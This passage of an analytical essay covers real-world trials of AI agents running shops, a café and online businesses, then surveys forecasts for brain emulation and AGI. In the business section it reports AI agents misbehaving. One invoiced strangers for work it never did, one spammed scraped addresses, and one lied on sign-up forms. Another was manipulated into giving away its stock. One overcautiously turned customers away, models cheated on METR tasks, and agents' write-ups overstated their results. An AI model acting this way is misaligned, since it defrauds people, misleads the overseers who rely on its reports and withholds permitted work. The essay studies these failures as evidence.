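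For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It still had to check with a person before buying anything.

Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the better models. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Two other changes would probably have helped even the old model. Employees got tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from engraved tungsten.

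An AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions, may have been the least useful addition. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A separate agent that designed custom clothing was more successful, partly because its job didn't overlap with Claudius's.

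The agents were still easy to fool. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

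People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers. Some of this help can be treated as a business expense. For example, Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it may restock its vending machines for a fee when an agent asks. It is harder to put a price on other help, such as advice that stops an illegal contract.

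### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

By spring 2026, Andon Labs thought vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, according to the launch announcement quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company leased a shop for three years at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April, selling candles, books, snacks and other small goods.

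Luna chose the stock, hired painters and a contractor, and interviewed about 20 job applicants on Google Meet. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says that software constantly checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs if it breaks a rule. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

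Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The store lost $13,000 in April. It closed for three days because Luna had failed to schedule any staff, as NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

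Reports of the later losses conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the store was down $62,000 after four months. But according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, TIME reported that the store had $61,186 left after five months, a loss of about $39,000. Both could be right only if the store gained about $23,000 in a month. Entrepreneur probably confused the money left with the money lost.

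Five months' rent was $37,500, nearly as much as the total loss. If the rent came out of Luna's account, sales almost covered the other costs charged to the account. If Andon Labs paid the rent or wages separately, the store lost more than the drop in its bank balance. After April, the balance fell by roughly $7,000 a month. At that rate, the money would run out in spring 2027, less than halfway through the lease.

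In mid-September the store still wasn't profitable, and Slashdot's summary of a visit by the local news site SFGATE mentions no customers and nothing useful for sale. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market Andon Labs. Luna was instructed to make a profit. The founders, however, say they aren't seeking retail profits and want to learn what an AI manager can and can't do, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

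Luna was a very lenient manager. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time it told them not to worry. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the store. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee told the New York Times.

One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, but then lost track of it. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, Andon Labs told Luna, which was running on Claude Opus 4.8, to search its memory for the rules. Luna found them and suggested a verbal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a member of Andon Labs' staff said that several conversations about lateness had already taken place and asked whether the worker was "really the right fit". People at the company reviewed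 the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted that this was a leading question. The company tried the same scenario on seven models and said most would also have fired the worker. That doesn't show that any of them would have noticed the problem unprompted.

Luna could be firm about an immediate problem. When an employee left the shop unattended, it told them to come straight back. It was much worse at noticing a pattern that built up over weeks, and a newer model didn't solve this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

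Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has an AI manager called Mona. In its first week of buying stock, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that were supposed to use fresh ones. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

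Like Luna, Mona approved every request for time off, according to LobsterBlog. Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. So an AI-run workplace can satisfy a demanding regulator, at least with a company behind it, but this doesn't mean the workplace is run well.

### Fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

Luna and Mona started with business premises, and Claudius had customers nearby. In two trials later in 2026, AI agents had only a small budget and a computer, and had to find a way to make money.

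The first, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it, so it began invoicing strangers for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the fake invoices, which came to $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to do nothing most of the time, and one stayed idle for over 40 hours straight.

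Andon Labs set stricter rules for Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, which it published on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website, email and a browser, and the agents could create more agents to help. They couldn't use human help or contact potential customers who hadn't approached them first. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

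All 15 businesses lost money. The last column of the table uses the results that Andon Labs lists for each one.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95–503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130–311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the company thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Astra was still right about the scoring, because a manager that left all its money in the bank would have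 beaten all three models.

Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold much. Its customers mostly bought energy-code reports for building permits and same-day printed funeral programmes. The funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, because Fable 5.2 spent so much on it.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical website run by people. Its five businesses lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711. At a 4% conversion rate, the same clicks would have brought in

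$$698 \times \frac{4}{1.7} \approx \$1{,}640,$$

which would have left the five businesses only about $70 short of breaking even between them. This assumes that customers spent the same amount each and that extra orders cost almost nothing to fill. Fable 5.2 was therefore closer to a profit than its second place suggests.

But these figures all exclude the cost of running the models. In the Bottleneck trial, the agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else. If the MMM-Bench agents used as much per business, computing would add about $6,000 to the combined loss of $2,742.

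### Poor judgement or a hard test?

Some of these failures had little to do with the rules. Claudius sold goods for less than they cost, Luna left a shop without staff, and Mona bought food that its kitchen couldn't cook. A competent manager would have avoided these mistakes with the information available. Luna, for example, had written the attendance policy that it failed to apply.

Leniency is harder to classify. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of Claudius's problems by making it behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper. Such training could also explain why Luna and Mona never refused time off. If so, the models may understand what a stricter manager would do, but the owner loses as much money as if they didn't.

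The design of the trials also made it harder to find customers. A new website has little time in 77 hours to appear in search results, collect reviews or attract repeat customers, so the agents depended on advertising. The ban on approaching strangers removed a common way for a new company to find its first customers. The ban may not have mattered much, though, since the agents in the Bottleneck trial had no such ban and still sold nothing.

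Some obstacles exist only because an AI isn't a person. Sign-up forms had a date-of-birth field, which a human founder could fill in. Fable 5.2 refused to invent a date because that would be a false statement about identity. Neon lied by making one up twice, which let it finish tasks that the other two passed to a human. An agent without a body also can't put stock on a shelf or check whether a room has a stove. These limits affect whether AI can run a business alone, but they are weak evidence of how well it thinks.

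Nobody gave human founders the same money, time and rules, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Many people would also fail to make a profit within 77 hours of starting a business. The 4% conversion rate probably comes mostly from websites that have had far longer to improve, so it isn't a fair substitute for a human comparison. Andon Market has no matching human-run store to compare it with either, and an experienced shopkeeper might struggle to pay $7,500 a month by selling candles and books. Petersson and one of the store's employees both think a human manager would have fired the late worker sooner, and they are probably right, but that is only one decision.

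A better trial would give human founders and AI agents the same budgets for several months, and count the cost of the founders' time and the computing. Each founder or model should run several businesses, because one lucky product could easily decide the result.

### What the gap implies for AGI

The best models made large profits in Vending-Bench 2, but these are hard to compare directly with the much weaker results from MMM-Bench because the tasks differ. In Vending-Bench 2, the simulated manager takes over a vending machine that already has a location and customers, whereas the MMM-Bench agents had to think of something to sell and persuade strangers to buy it within three days.

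Project Vend is the fairest real comparison for a simulated vending machine. Its results improved as the models did, though better tools also helped, so simulation may be a reasonable guide to how well AI can run a vending machine. The gap between simulated and real performance is much wider when the work includes supervising people, spotting problems that nobody has pointed out, or finding customers.

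People who doubt that AGI is close can argue that these are the parts of management that simulations leave out. Fable 5 planned well ahead in the simulated football game, but it saw no problem with a shop opening an hour and a half late. The game repeatedly paused for decisions, whereas a shop manager has to notice when one is needed. On this view, high scores in simulations show that a model can solve management problems once somebody has set them up, which is only part of a manager's job.

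On a more optimistic reading, the models already have most of the necessary ability and lack suitable software and training. Luna proposed a sensible response to the lateness as soon as it had the handbook to consult. A weekly reminder to compare attendance with the policy might have been enough, and simple procedures had already helped Claudius. Developers can also change how lenient a model is. Petersson says they are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless", although he doubts that people would want to work for such models. From MMM-Bench, Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

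The optimistic reading explains the leniency well. It is less convincing about the forgotten schedules and unnoticed patterns, because someone has to foresee each problem before writing a reminder for it. A system that relies on people for that isn't yet doing nearly all of a manager's cognitive work, so these trials are evidence against the claim that AGI in the stricter sense has already arrived. They are much weaker evidence that it is far away, because better memory and more initiative are ordinary goals for AI developers, and nothing in these trials suggests that achieving them requires copying a brain.

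## How emulation forecasts are justified

Nobody has emulated even a mouse brain, so forecasters can't extrapolate from a record of improving emulations as they can from AI test scores. They can extrapolate trends in what an emulation needs, such as computing power, calculate how long a task would take with known equipment, or ask experts. Most published forecasts combine these methods, and they usually depend more on judgement than their precise dates suggest.

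### The workshop poll and the roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need, taken at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind their roadmap. The poll did not cover when an emulation would arrive, and the roadmap names only 13 workshop participants. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad mental modules down to quantum physics. Most people at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of simple spiking neurons to models that track chemicals inside each cell. Two thought something coarser might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states of proteins.

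The answer matters because each extra level takes far more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a given sum would buy a computer able to emulate a human brain at natural speed. In the table, the earlier year in each range assumes that computing gets cheaper at the rate it had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes the slower rate for ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million | Earliest year for $1 billion |
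|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | $10^{18}$ | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5: electrical activity within each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6: chemical concentrations as well | $10^{25}$ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |

Moving from level 4 to level 6 delays the date by 25 to 45 years, so the range of levels that people in the poll agreed on leaves the date uncertain by decades. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. They estimated only when computers would be powerful enough, and assumed that the scanning and neuroscience would be ready by then.

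The faster trend has already failed. It implied that $1 billion would buy a level 5 computer in 2022, the year Nvidia introduced the H100. An H100 performs about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, so a level 5 computer would take 150 million of them. To fit the $1 billion budget, each would have had to cost about $7, but they cost thousands of times as much. Only the slower trend, which gives 2049, still supports the roadmap's conclusion.

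### Sandberg's model: the latest of three dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the scan and the neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model deals with uncertainty by brute force. The computer picks a random value for each unknown, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result comes up. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

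$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Suppose that in one run a scanner works by 2041, neuroscientists can interpret the scan by 2052, and a large enough computer becomes affordable in 2066. The forecast from that run is 2066, the latest of the three dates, so a better scanner would not change it.

| Input | Values the model can pick | Where they come from |
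|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on level 5, with a standard deviation of one level | The workshop poll |
| Money for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely | Assumption |
| Price of computing | S-shaped curves that eventually level off | Past prices and performance |
| Start of serious scanning research | Some time in the 30 years from 2014 | Assumption |
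| Time from then to a working scanner | Centred on 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 | Comparison with the effort to map the human genome |
| Time from then to enough neuroscience | Standard deviation of 30 years | Assumption |

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Half the successful runs produced an emulation by 2064, the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% did so before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

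Which requirement is met last would affect how much warning people get. If it is hardware, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals already and be waiting for a bigger computer. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation at once.

All these dates assume that emulation is possible. Sandberg left out the chance that nobody can ever turn a scan into a working model, because he saw no way to estimate it. A later survey of neuroscientists gives a rough figure. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked how likely it was that a preserved brain, together with recordings from other animals of the same species, could in theory be used to produce an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was 40%,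 rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive. An emulation that didn't need to keep a particular animal's memories should be easier to produce.

Sandberg acknowledges that the model mostly combines assumed distributions, "in this case the author's own guesses". Past data support only its estimates of the price of computing. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the forecast date changes.

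### How the computing data changed the answer

An earlier version of the model used computing data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and it gave a median of 2059. Sandberg then replaced that data with a 2006 dataset from Koh and Magee. He also tried a simple exponential trend, in which computing keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate forever.

| | Nordhaus data | Koh and Magee data | Exponential trend |
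|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2059 | 2064 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2047–2074 | 2053–2080 | 2101–2129 |
| Chance before 2040 | 10% | 2.4% | |
| Runs in which computing never gets cheap enough | 51% | 20% | None |

The median moved five years later, from 2059 to 2064, but the share of runs that failed altogether fell from 51% to 20%. The published dates leave out failed runs. When those runs are counted, the earlier version gave about a 25% chance of emulation by 2059, and the later version gives 40% by 2064. The newer data therefore raised the estimated chance of emulation overall. Many of the additional successes probably came late, after a long wait for hardware.

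Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, criticised the earlier version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His main complaint was that, under its S-shaped curves, the price of computing falls to a floor by about 2040 and stays there forever. He accepted that physics limits computers and that prices might fall more slowly, but he found it very implausible that computing would stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than growing a brain. He also objected that the money available for a project never increases in the model, as if economic growth had stopped.

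Hanson has a good case against the floor, but in Sandberg's model, removing it would delay emulation while making eventual success certain. The exponential version has no floor, and its median is 51 years later. Sandberg explains that a single exponential curve follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000, whereas an S-shaped curve can rise steeply before it levels off. Both curves are fitted to past data, and the choice between them affects the forecast far more than the choice of dataset.

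Economic growth would have less effect. A budget that grew by 3% a year would slightly more than quadruple in 50 years. On the roadmap's trends, computing gets ten times cheaper every four to six years, so the extra money would bring the hardware date forward by only two to four years. Growth could matter more in runs where prices had reached the floor, because a larger budget would then be the only way to afford the computer.

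### A billion-dollar ceiling in 2026

The $1 billion upper limit for computing in Sandberg's model now looks low. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026, most of it on AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* puts the latest quarterly total for those four and Oracle at $230.4 billion, or about $2.5 billion a day. A single AI training run can cost between $100 million and $1 billion, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

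A project with $100 billion for computing could buy the same computer seven to thirteen years earlier than a project with $1 billion. The AI figures show that this much money exists, but not that anyone would spend it on emulating a brain. The model also sets no limit on spending for scanning, which could easily cost more than the computer.

Emulation may also need less computing than Sandberg assumed. The roadmap's level 5 estimate is about 700 times the $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second in the more realistic model that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, though that model leaves out long-term learning. On the roadmap's trends, a 700-fold reduction would make the hardware available another 11 to 18 years earlier. With more money and a lower computing requirement, hardware would be the last requirement met much less often, and the date would depend more on neuroscience, the input with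 the least evidence.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues attribute the 50% chance of emulation by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which people then checked and revised. Because the roadmap came out of a workshop of specialists, a reader could easily mistake 2064 for their shared view. The workshop contributed to that date mainly through its poll on how much detail an emulation would need.

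### Schons's dates

Schons gives the most specific recent forecast. If researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates and budgets optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times as high, and he allows an error of 10 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. A delay of that length would put the human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

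Schons relied on technological trends and on conversations with more than 50 researchers, but extending the trends alone gives later dates. Recordings would take about another 55 years to cover a whole human brain if they kept improving at their average rate since the 1980s, as calculated in an earlier section. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and even at that faster rate, covering a whole brain would take about 50 years.

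Extrapolating the cost of mapping gives a similar result. Schons puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, and about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human brain for $30 billion would require a cost of about 35 cents per neuron. If costs kept falling at their average rate over the past four decades, they would reach that level in the mid-2060s.

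His central date therefore depends on two departures from past trends. Software must take over nearly all the proofreading, which has begun to happen, and researchers must learn to predict what neurons do from their structure and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative. His budget also depends on a sharp fall in costs, because he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment.

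He doesn't expect AI to shorten the schedule much, because so much of the work involves handling tissue. The forecast is best read as an informed judgement about what a well-funded programme might achieve if its main gambles succeeded.

### Dates based on imaging

The estimate of 25 to 50 years from Collins and colleagues, or 2049 to 2074 counting from 2024, is only for a human connectome. They calculated how long existing and proposed microscopes would take to scan a human brain on a given budget. For example, 333 of the fastest expansion microscopes they considered would cost $100 million and take 34 years, and ten times as many could do it in less than four. These calculations don't produce the range, because Collins and colleagues also had to judge when the technology would be ready. They call their estimate highly uncertain.

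Collins and colleagues expect a complete map later than Sandberg's assumptions imply. If every start year in his model was equally likely, a working scanner arrives in about 2041 on average. Their range for a complete map is 8 to 33 years after that. With their dates in the model, scanning would hold up emulation in far more than 8% of runs. Much of this disagreement may be about money, since Sandberg assumed that somebody would start and fund a serious scanning project by 2044.

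### Asking neuroscientists, forecasters and preservation specialists

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, 230 of whom finished the survey. They asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one worm, and asked the same about a mouse and a human.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
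|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical neuroscientist thus expects a worm emulation at about the time Schons expects a human one. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because the survey required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the brain it was based on, while Schons is forecasting an emulation of a generic human brain. The answer choices were also coarse, jumping from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so someone who expected an emulation in 2112 would have had to choose 2125. The survey also predates Google's release of PATHFINDER, which made proofreading much faster.

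In October 2025, the 173 people forecasting on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) together expected the first full emulation in November 2073. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) were more doubtful, thinking that emulation might never happen and that, if it did, it would probably come in the distant future or after AGI. They cited the field's record, including the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that one respondent said had failed to deliver on its ambitions. Past failures are a good reason to distrust a promised date, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen with much better microscopes and far more money.

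Another 2025 survey, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues), polled people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Of the 46 practitioners invited, 22 responded. When asked which of three revival methods would be available first, 64% chose emulation, 23% chose repairing cells in place, and 9% chose rebuilding the body with molecular nanotechnology. On average, respondents gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive somebody preserved by 2025.

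Neither question asked for a date. The survey's timelines for revival are for reversing cryopreservation, which means restoring to health a laboratory animal or person that was cooled for storage. "First" meant before other ways of reviving the dead, so the 64% is not evidence that emulation will arrive before AGI.

### What each forecast rests on

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Main basis |
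|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Affordable computing for a human emulation | Before 2050 | Trends |
| Sandberg | Any human emulation | 2064 | Computing trends, plus judgement about scanning and neuroscience |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s | Judgement, informed by trends and costs |
| Collins and colleagues | A human connectome | 2049–2074 | Judgement, informed by a cost model |
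| Metaculus | A full human emulation | 2073 | Judgement |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A human emulation indistinguishable from the original | 2125 | Judgement |
| McKenzie and colleagues | The first way to revive preserved people | None | Judgement |

People who think emulation is hopeless rarely attend workshops on it or spend years working in biostasis. McKenzie and colleagues found respondents through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference, and several of them work for or run organisations that preserve people. They acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic, partly because some depend on the field for their income. Schons's interviews probably have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the researchers who know most about emulation are often trying to achieve it.

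The neuroscientists were less likely to have responded out of enthusiasm for emulation, because their invitation described a survey about memory without mentioning emulation, and the researchers paid them $20 or $75 to complete it. But only 7% of the larger group and 12% of the smaller one responded, and nobody knows how the others would have answered.

The earlier forecasts are also less independent than they look. Randal Koene and Todd Huffman attended the 2007 workshop and co-wrote the 2024 imaging review, which acknowledges Sandberg's help. Schons thanks Sandberg and Collins. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that human emulation is probably a few decades away, but it is an article about the report that Schons led. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

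This is a reason to give the neuroscientists' later dates some weight, but specialists can also be too pessimistic. The AI researchers Hanson questioned knew their subfields well, and their answers implied that human-level AI was centuries away. Neuroscientists who spend their careers studying synapses, and see how little anyone understands about even one, could be making the same mistake.

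## How AGI forecasts are justified, and the odds on the order

AGI forecasters have years of test results to work from, but they disagree about which trends to extend and how good a system must be to count as AGI. Recent central estimates range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

### Surveys and prediction markets

In the largest survey, thousands of AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report a median answer of 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted a year before. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the respondents answered in 2023, before the last three years of progress.

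The same survey gave a median of 2116 for full automation of labour, 69 years after its median for machines that beat people at every task. Such machines should also be able to do every job, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Sarma and colleagues say that different framings can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The survey is therefore better evidence of which way expert opinion is moving than of when AGI will arrive.

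Prediction markets let people bet on a date, while forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine many users' estimates. Both need rules for settling a question, so they tend to define AGI as passing a list of tests. Metaculus has a weaker and a stronger version, and some of the criteria involve robotics, which AGI doesn't strictly need. By 2025, the estimated wait on these questions had fallen from about 50 years to about five.

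Markets react to news much faster than surveys do. But Sarma and colleagues note that hardly any AGI forecasts have been settled, so nobody can check who is good at making them. A strong record on other subjects may not help much. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that "superforecasters", who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated that progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

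Some forecasters instead project how much computing power developers will be able to afford and compare it with an estimate of how much AGI needs. In early 2026, these models and the prediction markets both forecast AGI in the 2030s. The weak point of the models is the estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. Emulation forecasts have a similar weakness, because they depend on an estimate of how much detail an emulation requires.

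### Test scores and task length

Forecasters are fairly good at predicting test scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their biggest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

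Predicting a model's test score is easier than knowing which score would amount to AGI. Leading tests also tend to stop being useful within two years, as models approach full marks. The evaluation group METR avoids this second problem by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter measure. Task length has no upper limit, so forecasters can extend the trend until it reaches projects that take people months or years.

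The measurement gets less reliable as tasks get longer. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that its 50% task length was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If task length doubled every six months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours would equal more than two years of progress. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

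Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) is closer to what an employer cares about. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

A percentage can't keep rising sixteenfold a year, so it makes more sense to extend the odds of success. These went from

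$$\frac{0.025}{0.975} \approx 0.026 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.413}{0.587} \approx 0.70,$$

a 27-fold increase in 13 months. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, about 13 times higher again. At the same rate, AI would get there in about ten months, or around September 2027.

Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and this trend depends heavily on the newest model. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 21%. Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost six in ten projects, even though a freelance project usually comes with a client who has already decided what they want. When Fable 5.2 had to start businesses from nothing, all of them lost money.

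### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, each model helps build the next one and progress could accelerate. Forecasters have therefore begun to focus more on research inside AI companies than on public test scores.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

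This conclusion is based largely on an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

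Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress only doubled. Either they overestimated the benefit or much of AI research depends on things that faster workers can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run. Both are probably partly true, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

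Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. So outsiders can check the trend in test scores much more easily than they can check the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

Another test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), suggests what AI researchers still lack. Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently published that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose models that had never seen the paper and let them run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

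The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

These findings are compatible. At Anthropic, people still choose the research direction and AI does much of the work, whereas Epoch AI's test required models to come up with the idea too. METR also studied stronger, unreleased models. Epoch AI compared the models with only one human invention, and most human researchers would probably fail to match a good published method on demand. The test is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 couldn't replace a company's best researchers, but weaker evidence about the models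 of 2027.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's forecasts five days after METR's report. The forecasts use two milestones, one narrower than AGI and one stricter than AGI.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
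|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

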